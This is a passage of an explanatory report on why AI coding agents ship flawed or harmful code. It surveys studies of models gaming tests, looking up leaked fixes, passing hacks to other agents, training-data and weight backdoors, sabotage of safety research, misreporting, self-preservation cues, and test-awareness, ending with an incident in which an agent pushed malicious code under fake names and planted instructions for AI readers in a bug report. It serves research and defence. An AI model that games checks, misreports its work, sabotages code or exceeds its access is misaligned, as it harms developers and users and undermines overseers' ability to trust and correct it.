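The researchers then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, with up to three tests visible for each problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 percent before the training to 38 percent after it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4 to 41 percent for a version specialized in coding. On a harder set of problems, the rates reached 10 to 14 percent. The models usually cheated in a different way than before, by writing the answers to the visible tests into the code, so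 they had learned something more general than one trick. The trained models were told that only passing the tests would count, but the untrained models were told the same thing and rarely cheated.

These problems have no exact check for cheating, so the team used an LLM judge, which agreed with human annotators in 75 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model and the problem set. A solution that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones did not automatically count as reward hacking. The researchers classed one function as reward hacking because it only stored the answers to the visible tests. Another function, meant to add up how long a series of effects lasted, failed when two effects overlapped. It passed the visible tests because they contained no overlaps, but the researchers classed it as an ordinary bug. SpecBench's formula would show a gap for both functions.

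The models in these experiments were small and answered in a single step, which is very different from how coding agents work. But a commercial model learned a similar behavior during Poolside's training run, though Poolside had not intended it.

### When models look up the answer

In a November 2026 study, Gui tested whether current models look for a known solution when none is available. The study used eight recent models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Each model attempted each of 20 tasks three times. The tasks came from three large open-source projects, including Linux. The models could read the code and propose a fix, but they had no internet access, and Gui had removed everything later than the bug from the project's history.

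Gui recorded attempts to reach the fix and graded them by how far they strayed from normal engineering. Looking for later versions of the project was the least serious, trying to recover deleted records was worse, and searching the rest of the machine was the worst. Gui did not count ordinary reading of the project's history or remembering the fix from training.

Nearly every model made such attempts, and more models tended to make them on harder tasks. No model made any on two of the tasks, which were to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice and to add a missing label for a type of image file. The models differed a great deal. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine of the ten tasks that did not come from Linux. Kimi K2.7 Code's only recorded search was on a task about build settings, where Gui considers looking at the installed software part of the job.

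The study gives no overall rate, and it counts attempts whether or not they succeeded. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash tried to download the current version of the code, confirmed that the connection was down, looked for later versions in the project, and finally worked out the fix itself. Gui thinks models learned this behavior in training environments that leaked the answer. *Countdown-Code* and the Poolside case make that plausible, but Gui did not examine how any of these models were trained.

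The only problem found with Claude Opus 4.8 was one search on the same build-settings task. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a very different result for the same model at its highest effort setting. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding agent. An auditing agent there read 731 of the model's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and judged that the model had looked up 63 percent of its successful fixes, mostly on the public web. When the team removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

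A blocked network does not explain why Opus 4.8 looked so much better in Gui's study, because Gui also counted failed attempts. The two studies used different tasks, tools and settings, any of which might matter. Cursor found, for instance, that agents cheated more when instructed to keep working without stopping.

Cursor's figures also show that agents look up answers they could have worked out. The model solved about 55 percent of all tasks by looking up the fix (63 percent of the 87.1 percent it solved), yet its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't do so. Even if it then solved every task it had previously failed, it must have solved at least half of the looked-up ones without help.

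A fix that the agent looked up usually works, because it is the one the project adopted. But the benchmark score is misleading, because people take it as a sign of how the agent will do on problems that nobody has solved yet. Whether looking up a fix counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines it by what the agent did, so an agent that alters the tests counts even if its answer is correct. SpecBench defines it by the result, so an agent that copied a complete, working program would have no gap.

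### How it spreads between agents

Agents often work in teams and reuse each other's code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent's way of gaming tests can pass to others. They trained agents based on small open models, using a test program with known weaknesses, until the agents often exploited them. The experiments used two of these agents as sources, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and the other on Gemma-3-12B. The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test program and failed a strict one.

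They then gave 14 other models up to ten passing programs from one source as reference material for a new task. With ten programs from the Qwen source, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted hacks 84.9 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 77 percent of the time. The rate was 17.4 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5. Most open models stayed near zero. Hacks from the Gemma source spread less, probably because its trick had no obvious connection to the task, whereas the Qwen source's trick looked like ordinary supporting code for tests.

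GPT-5.5 did worse after receiving feedback. When its first submission failed and it could see the error messages, it then produced a hack in 24.9 percent of cases, again with ten programs from the Qwen source.

The researchers also arranged agents in chains, in which each one learned from the agent before it and only the first saw the source's code. They worked out when hacks would multiply along such a chain. Suppose that each agent sees k earlier programs and that a small fraction x of all such programs are hacks. The chance that an agent sees a hack is then about kx. Let θ be the probability that it produces a hack after seeing one, and u the probability that it passes the tests when it sees none. Among the passing programs it hands on, the fraction of hacks is about Rx, where

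R = kθ / u

Hacks become more common along the chain if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. For example, with k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is about 0.63 if the agents pass 80 percent of tasks without hacks, so the hacks die out. If they pass only 25 percent, R is 2, and the fraction of hacks doubles at each step while it is still small.

The experiments fit this pattern. Across all tasks, honest solutions tended to dilute the hacks. On tasks the models found hard, hacks persisted in several chains after their source was gone, and in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, hacks became more common. The code in those chains also accumulated increasingly persuasive comments justifying the hacks.

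Hacks could spread between agents without shared code. When the Qwen source wrote plans in plain language for other agents to follow, Llama 3.3 70B produced a hack on as many as 40.9 percent of problems. With plans from an ordinary version of the same Qwen model, no agent produced hacks on more than 1 percent of problems. Separate reviewer agents blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the tests had passed.

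A small trial described in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) had a very different result. Mawer, a software developer, planted an approved test hack in a project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the hack, so the true rate of copying in that setting is probably below 1.5 percent. No run removed the hack either. Mawer contrasts this with a Harvard preprint in which 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and concludes that the rules for accepting work matter more than what is already in the code.

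### Whether changes to training and instructions help

If rewarding test results causes the problem, changing the reward should reduce it. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B by cutting the reward whenever the model passed the test without solving the puzzle. The largest cut lowered its cheating rate on HumanEval from 38 to 15 percent, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles honestly. A strict instruction not to touch the test also suppressed cheating, but the model then stopped solving puzzles altogether.

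Instructions have partly helped elsewhere. Poolside told its agent not to copy solutions, which reduced the copying but didn't end it. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents setting up software made substitutes for missing components, and did so less often when told not to. Some broke the rule after quoting it, so they can't have overlooked it. The study's samples were small.

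Evidence on whether newer models cheat less is mixed. One test uses coding problems that have no honest solution, so a model can pass only by cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5 percent of such problems, or 20.0 percent when told not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0 percent, or 37.5 percent when told not to. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a model that breaks fewer tests can still search for answers more often. In Cursor's tests, closing off the web and project history lowered Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro by less than a point and lowered the newer Opus 4.8's score by 14 points.

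## The view that outsiders plant it through training data and models

Many security researchers worry more about outsiders sabotaging a model before developers use it than about carelessness or test-gaming, which produce bad software without anyone wanting it to fail. An attacker could plant examples in the model's training data, or alter the finished model, to make it write harmful software for strangers.

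The developer who uses such a model may have done nothing wrong. A clear specification and fair tests are little help if the model behaves well until it meets a condition that only the attacker knows. The company that trained the model may also be blameless if it collected the planted examples along with millions of ordinary web pages.

### Where an outsider can reach a model

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists training datasets and finished models among the parts of an AI agent that an attacker could corrupt. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web, where anyone can post. In fine-tuning, developers then train the model on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a job such as programming. Outside contractors often supply these examples, and Souly, Rando and colleagues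 (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could be one of those contractors, though researchers know less about how practical that would be.

Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Engineers call a saved copy a checkpoint. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models, fine-tune them and publish the result as an improved version. An intruder could also change the weights where a company stores them.

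Attackers have much more control through some of these routes than others. Someone who posts a web page depends on a developer collecting it and on its effect surviving the rest of the training, whereas someone who fine-tunes and publishes a model controls everything except who downloads it.

### Why quality tests miss it

If a backdoored model misbehaves on one task in 10,000 and a company tests it on 500 tasks before adopting it, the chance that none of them triggers the backdoor is 0.9999 to the power of 500, or about 95 percent. An attacker can raise that to 100 percent by choosing a trigger that appears in no public benchmark. Held-out tests exposed the C compiler that looked up its answers, because it failed on every new program. They would expose a backdoored model only if one of them happened to contain the trigger.

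Mada demonstrated this with code in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. He works for AISLE, a company that sells AI security products. He fine-tuned five open-weight models, from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, to repair security bugs and to add one harmless line if the code belonged to a particular project. Every model repaired the bug in all 941 test prompts. Each added the line in all 613 prompts from the chosen project and in none of the 328 others. The training cost about $30 in computing.

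The test was narrower than it appears from those figures, because 463 of the 613 prompts came from four files. The extra line also printed the word "Hacked", which a reviewer reading the diff would probably notice. Mada showed that a model can single out one project and alter only its code, but did not show that a well-hidden flaw would get past the project's reviewers.

### What Microsoft's researchers showed in November 2026

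On November 12, 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. Detailed results appear in *Kerkoporta*, a paper from the same month by Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) that shares three authors with *Trained to betray*. Syros and colleagues took the part of an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it and then has no further control over it.

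The researchers used two small Qwen models, which people can run on their own computers. Each backdoor either deleted the working files, leaked the user's commands or opened the user's machine to remote control. The researchers then gave the agents harmless tasks in five popular open-source projects that were not in the training data, and put the backdoor's trigger where the agents would come across it.

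The attack's success depended heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned. With one poisoned example for every two clean ones, it succeeded in 84 to 95 percent of trials. With one for every four, it succeeded in 33 to 63 percent. With one for every ten, or a lower ratio, it never worked on the unfamiliar projects, although it sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data. The highest success rate, 96.2 percent, came after further training meant to restore the model's programming skill. The model almost never produced the harmful command when the condition was absent.

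That further training also made the backdoored models look better in quality tests. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the smaller model scored 35.6 percent and its clean version 31.0 percent, so a user choosing by that score would pick the backdoored one. The larger model did not recover as well. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, it scored 47.3 percent against 54.3 percent for its clean version, mostly because it ran out of time more often. A careful user might notice the seven-point drop but would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

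These attacks harm the user's computer, but the software the agent delivers may be sound. The deceptive content may then be in the agent's report. Syros and colleagues give an example in which the agent's final reply covers the requested task but omits the attacker's command. For flawed code, they cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment in which a model wrote vulnerable code under a chosen condition and secure code otherwise. Further safety training did not remove the behavior.

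Two days before the warning about poisoned datasets, Microsoft published a technique called Lazarus, which does not involve training data. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker who can change a model's stored weights could plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that a compromised account or storage system could provide that access, which exposes models a company built itself as well as ones it downloaded.

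### The 250-document result

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data. That would make large models safer, because they train on so much text that an attacker could not plant even a tiny percentage of it. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

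Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of that text.

The planted behavior was mild. The model produced gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers chose this behavior partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, by comparing how improbable the model's text was on 300 prompts with and without the phrase.

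A model that sabotages software has to write a working program with a flaw that people will overlook, which is harder than producing gibberish. It also has to keep doing so after developers train it to be a useful assistant, a stage that the 72 models never went through. In a separate test by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic acknowledges that the result from the 72 models may not hold for backdoored code, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve than gibberish. However, Mada cites a 2025 study that planted a backdoor in a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000.

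A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behavior in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of three small models, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The poison made up 0.1 percent of the text, or about 500,000 documents. When the trigger was a condition that could arise naturally in a user's request, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the prompts that met the condition. The figure was 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to insert. On ordinary tests, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones.

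With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the figure fell to 1.4 percent in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which was barely enough to produce one fixed command, although 250 documents with 420,000 tokens had reliably produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning could make an agent write subtle flaws suited to each project. But the attack grew stronger with model size, from 13.1 percent for their smallest model to 92.7 percent for their largest under the natural condition, and commercial models are far larger than any they tested.

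Planting the documents may be harder than writing them. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting their text into the training data at all. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

### DeepSeek's code under politically sensitive prompts

A model can write worse code under some conditions even if nobody planned it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only an irrelevant phrase about who the code was for. It tried 121 variations and collected five answers to each task under each variation. An LLM judge then rated how secure the code was. On 85 answers that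 a person had also rated, the judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

Without any such phrase, 19 percent of the answers had severe vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike highlights this as an increase of "almost 50%", which amounts to about 20 more vulnerable answers out of 250. With 121 variations, one gap of that size could arise by chance. But chance gaps would be no more likely on politically sensitive topics than on others, and CrowdStrike also found significant increases for mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

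In one case, when asked to write payment software for a financial institution in Tibet, the model put secret values directly into the code and produced a program that was not valid in the language it was using. It still described the program as following "PayPal's best practices". When the request did not mention Tibet, its answer was secure.

CrowdStrike says it cannot determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which could then have affected its code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow matter makes it behave badly in others. If that explanation is right, the insecure code was an accident, even though it resembles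 what a backdoor would produce. Worse code for certain users is therefore not enough to show that someone planted the flaws.

### Demonstrations and real cases

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own models. They chose the poison, trained the model and made sure the condition appeared, so their success rates show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen. Attackers also have simpler options, such as publishing a malicious software package with a name similar to a popular one's.

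*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that researchers have found a related threat on public download sites, in model files that run malicious code as soon as someone loads them. These files attack the computer directly, and the model need not write anything harmful. Mada also says that model poisoning has already happened "in the wild", but the example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a model altered to give false information. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Pogorelec and to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026).

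None of these is a confirmed case of an outsider secretly training a model to write flawed software for unsuspecting developers. Such a case would be hard to recognize because the flaws would look like the many ordinary security mistakes that coding agents make. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that the attack is rare, but this view still has much less support from real projects than the views that the cause is error or test-gaming.

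### Provenance and scanning

Because tests can miss a backdoor, many recommended defenses concern provenance, meaning where data and models came from and whether anyone has changed them since. Microsoft recommends comparing every model checkpoint with the original it supposedly derives from. Pogorelec explains that normal fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while an edit like Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. The comparison would probably be less useful against a backdoor that an attacker planted by fine-tuning, as Syros and colleagues did, and it cannot help if the original was already poisoned.

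Developers can prefer trusted data sources and screen out suspicious documents, but the screening has to be almost perfect. A filter that caught 99 percent of the 500,000 documents in the pretraining experiment would let through 5,000, twice as many as in the run where a weak backdoor survived. Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either.

Scanners for model files look for code that runs when the file is loaded, not for behavior stored in the weights. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits to the weights, but Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher quoted by Pogorelec, cautions that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

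Developers can also limit what an agent can do by running it in isolation, restricting its network access and requiring a person to approve risky commands. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, since an attacker's command has to run before it can do harm. These limits offer little protection against a flaw in the code the agent submits, because the flaw does its damage after a maintainer has merged the code.

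## The view that a model may sabotage its own work

A model could write harmful software even if no outsider had tampered with it, because ordinary training might leave it with an aim its developers did not intend. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests advanced models) have studied this possibility. None has concluded that current models are secretly working against their developers, but they worry because AI companies increasingly let models do important work with little supervision.

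Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It reports on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was then using heavily for its own programming. Anthropic argues that a model that writes much of an organization's critical code could insert security flaws or distort decisions, making a later disaster more likely. The report excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, but it covers more than deliberate sabotage. It includes harm that a model causes as a side effect of misbehavior, such as leaving a security hole behind when it gets around a restriction to finish a task.

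### Where a harmful aim might come from

Researchers call a model misaligned when its aims or behavior conflict with what its developers intended. Anthropic lists several ways this could happen. Training may reward the bad behavior directly, as when a model learns to game tests and keeps doing so in real use. Rewarding one fault may also produce others. This is called emergent misalignment, and CrowdStrike suggested it as an explanation for DeepSeek's insecure code. Or a model may pick up a pattern from its pretraining text that later training fails to remove. In the most worrying case, the model would hide its aim by behaving well during training, so that training never corrected it.

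Anthropic distinguishes a coherently misaligned model, which has the same harmful aim in most of what it does, from one that behaves badly only in certain contexts. It considers the coherent kind more dangerous because such a model could combine many small actions and would be ready to act whenever a good opportunity came up. But the coherent kind should also be easier to find, since many situations could reveal it.

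### Why code for AI research matters most

AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. According to Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), Claude models at Anthropic generate training data, write research code, monitor other agents and help assess newly trained models. UK AISI warns that a model in this position could weaken safeguards, put subtle bugs into monitoring systems or poison the training data of future models.

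Sabotage of AI research could do wider harm than a flaw in a payroll program, which harms the people on the payroll. A flaw in the code that measures whether models are safe could lead a company to release an unsafe one, and poisoned training data could pass a harmful aim on to a future model. Sabotage is also easy to explain away in research code, because experiments often fail for ordinary reasons. Anthropic concedes that deliberately poor work may look like innocent error.

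Four of the six dangers Anthropic analyzed involve research or software: poor work spread across many safety projects, interference with a few important ones, security flaws that later models could use, and poisoned training data. The other two involve a model running copies of itself without supervision. On the first danger, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to make staff draw fundamentally wrong conclusions about a major project, or to make a specific experiment take more than four times as long to get right. That estimate depends on people continuing to review the model's work. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people trust them more.

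Anthropic graded none of its protections against each danger above "moderate". For poisoned training data, it graded its data review and expected future safeguards "weak". Only the evidence that Mythos Preview was unlikely to try poisoning the data was graded "moderate", so the case for safety from this danger depends mostly on judging the model's tendencies correctly.

### Whether a model can and whether it will

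A model does harm of this kind only if it attempts it and the attempt succeeds:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Researchers measure a model's ability to sabotage by telling it to do something harmful and counting how often it succeeds. They measure its tendency to sabotage by giving it an opportunity to do harm, without asking it to, and seeing what it does. If a model attempted sabotage in one task out of 1,000 and 4 percent of its attempts succeeded, it would do harm in about four tasks out of 100,000.

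Early tests measured whether models were able to sabotage their work. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), one model tried to get bugs past a second model that reviewed its code. It succeeded about 10 percent of the time when the reviewer was Claude 3 Opus, but only about 1 percent of the time when it was the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Models' ability to do harm unnoticed has grown since then, though it was still limited in April 2026. In one test, models were told to carry out a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time when it wrote long reasoning, while earlier models almost never succeeded. Anthropic could not rule out that a model might do badly on such a test on purpose, but thought it unlikely.

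A model's tendency to sabotage is harder to measure than its ability, because it may behave badly only in situations nobody thought to test. Tendency can also fall as ability rises. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also probably the riskiest it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

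### Google DeepMind's tests

In *Gram* (May 2026), Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar tested how often Google's Gemini models sabotage their work when they have a reason to. A second model, the auditor, simulates a workplace and makes up the responses to the Gemini agent's commands, so nothing the agent does has real effects. In some of the 17 scenarios, a misaligned model would have a reason to protect itself or gain power. In others, sabotage would help the agent finish a legitimate task in a way the user plainly wouldn't want.

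DeepMind's post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that the Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, and in up to 8 percent when the auditor tried to provoke misbehavior instead of just observing. The researchers found two main causes. Sometimes the model recognized that the scene was fictional and played a rogue AI. At other times it pursued its assigned goal so hard that it ignored unstated limits. This second cause is close to test-gaming, and it seems to grow stronger as models become more capable.

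Lindner and colleagues looked more closely at a scene in which the model had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. They had another agent rebuild the scene in a fixed form and remove pieces of the text to see which ones affected sabotage. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2 to 0.2 percent. Also removing a description of the model as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment" reduced it further. They found that the rate generally came close to zero when scenes were more realistic and contained fewer nudges.

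The drop from 6.2 to 0.2 percent after the sentence about wiping weights was removed has two possible explanations. The sentence may have cued the model to act out a familiar story about a rebellious machine. Or the model may have been acting to preserve itself, and stopped because nothing threatened it any longer.

A second DeepMind study used more realistic tasks. Gemini models wrote and reviewed code in Google's safety research projects, with no planted flaws. Some tasks involved software that monitors models like the one under test, so a misaligned model would have had a reason to weaken it. Without special instructions, no model schemed against the safeguards. The researchers also tried ten instructions that encouraged the model to think about its situation or act more independently, and two of them led to scheming, only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That model schemed more often when the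 researchers also gave it a hidden goal, so the tests can detect scheming.

### The UK study and what a continuation test measures

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested four Claude models inside an imaginary AI company, as research agents that had to complete whole tasks without human help. The 297 scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the tested model's continued operation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that such variation is useful because, if a model did worse on safety research than on comparable research with another purpose, the purpose would be a likely cause.

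No model sabotaged a task unprompted. LLM judges flagged a few runs, but human reviewers found that the judges were wrong. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help, whereas earlier models often had. All four models sometimes finished only part of a task, and it is unclear whether this was because the task was difficult or because the model was reluctant.

A result of zero does not rule out rare sabotage. If each scenario is an independent trial, a model that sabotaged 1 percent of such tasks would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 297 without sabotage (0.99 to the power of 297). A rate well below 1 percent would probably go unnoticed but could still matter to a company whose agents do thousands of tasks a day.

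The researchers also ran a continuation test. They had another model produce records of an agent that had begun to sabotage a project, cut each record off partway, and presented it to the tested model as that model's own past work. They checked whether the model pointed out and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued it in 7 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none.

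According to UK AISI's summary of the study, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65 percent of the cases in which it continued the sabotage and the earlier record contained reasoning about it. The figure was 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why the models differ so much. These percentages come from the small share of runs in which a model continued the sabotage.

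A continuation test measures how a model responds to sabotage already under way, so the 7 percent is not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview would start sabotaging work. A record that opens with sabotage also gives a language model a pattern to continue. DeepMind's researchers object to a similar technique, in which the auditor writes misaligned reasoning into the agent's response, because it makes a test less informative about what the model would do on its own.

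The situation can still arise in practice, since one agent often takes over work that another has begun. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that test-gaming can spread this way. UK AISI also thinks that models which continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in untested situations, though it says the connection is unclear. Anthropic considered the result relevant to its risk assessment but noted that the initial bad behavior was artificial.

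### Role-play or good behavior for the test

Skeptics think the staged scenes produce most of the misbehavior. A model that reads about a threat to its existence may act out the story if the scene looks invented to it. Other researchers have the opposite worry, that a model that recognizes a test may behave better than in real work.

If models misbehave in tests mainly because they are role-playing, misbehavior should fall as tests become more realistic and should be very rare in ordinary use. If models instead behave well because they recognize the test, misbehavior should rise as tests become more realistic, and the models that notice tests most often may look safer than they are.

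Gram's results partly favor the skeptics. Fewer nudges should lower the rate of sabotage whether or not the model is role-playing, so only the effect of greater realism is evidence for role-play. The UK study gives the other side a reason for concern, because Opus 4.7, the only model that never continued sabotage, was also notably more likely than the others to remark unprompted that it might be in a test. With only four models, that could be a coincidence. When asked, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from records of real use.

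That last test may exaggerate how much models notice. A DeepMind researcher, replying to comments on the post, pointed out that spotting a test is much easier for a model if someone tells it that one of two records is a test. Counting only the times a model mentions a test without being asked may understate how much it notices, because it may notice a test and not mention it.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make tests more realistic. An auditor drafted several versions of each step, revised them with advice from a copy of the tested model, and used the version that the copy rated most like real use. A copy of the tested model then compared records of the tests with records of real use. A model that couldn't tell them apart would rate the test as more realistic about half the time.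 The method raised this rate from 10 to 26 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2 to 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, so both models could still usually tell the tests from real use.

In the more realistic tests, concerning behavior rose in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell in GPT-5.5. Neither reading alone predicts this mix of results. The measure also covers many kinds of misconduct besides sabotage, and the realistic tests contained different temptations from the original ones. The original tests often made the harm explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The realistic tests placed the harm within routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along more often, in many cases after identifying the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken. GPT-5.5 had lost points in the original tests mostly for drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic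 tests gave it less reason to take them.

So at least part of the change came from what the models had to do in the tests, whether or not they suspected they were being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues write that current models rarely appear to game such tests.

Anthropic tested how recognizing a test affects Mythos Preview's behavior by suppressing the internal activity that represents the idea of being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but the effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited. DeepMind found that Gemini models usually act more safely when they recognize a test. Sometimes they act less safely, for instance because they conclude that the test measures their skill at deception and that they should pass it. Recognizing a test can therefore shift behavior in either direction, and an average rate can hide the difference.

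Role-play may also be a less reassuring explanation than it sounds, because the damage to a project is real even if the agent was playing a villain. A DeepMind researcher wrote in the same discussion that a model whose behavior depends too much on particular phrases is in effect misaligned, because people will never keep all such phrases out of its work.

### Evidence from real use

Records of a model's ordinary work avoid both problems, because nobody staged the situations and there is no test for the model to recognize. Anthropic relied heavily on such records to assess Mythos Preview. The model sometimes broke rules to get past technical obstacles, usually in the open. Anthropic's monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million of the model's outputs. That count includes only what the monitoring caught, and ordinary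 work may not contain the unusual situations in which a model would misbehave. Anthropic found no sign of a hidden aim behind the rule-breaking. It thought that any security flaw Mythos Preview put into code would most likely be a side effect of working around an obstacle.

Anthropic's estimate of the overall risk from its models has risen. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated it as very low but not fully negligible. In its April 2026 report, Anthropic kept the "very low" rating but said the risk was higher than for previous models. It raised the rating to "low" in August, and later explained that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

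Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to weak security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault requires a hidden aim. In one of the incidents, in July, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organizations during a UK AISI test. Newer models have since behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognized the test.

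## What has happened in real projects, and how the harm differs from a false answer

Most tests for sabotage use simulated workplaces, where a model's actions have no real effects. In July 2026, agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute acted against real people. One of them, running Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and made up people to vouch for it.

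### The July 2026 incident

AISI was measuring how well models can hack. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models on an existing simulated network and a new one to compare the two networks, for a total of 122 runs.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, reports that the agent searched the public internet for terms connected with the fictional network, and that coincidental matches led it to two real developers. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), one match was a developer's email address, which used a domain name that the agent had already seen in the test's records. The agent wrongly concluded that it could get into the simulated network by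 putting harmful code into this developer's program myNetwork, a small network scanner unrelated to the test.

The agent opened a pull request on GitHub that looked like a fix for a crash. It researched the project's maintainers, wrote to them under invented names and sent them files, some of them harmful. It also posted a bug report on another of the developer's projects, containing instructions for any AI coding agent that read it.

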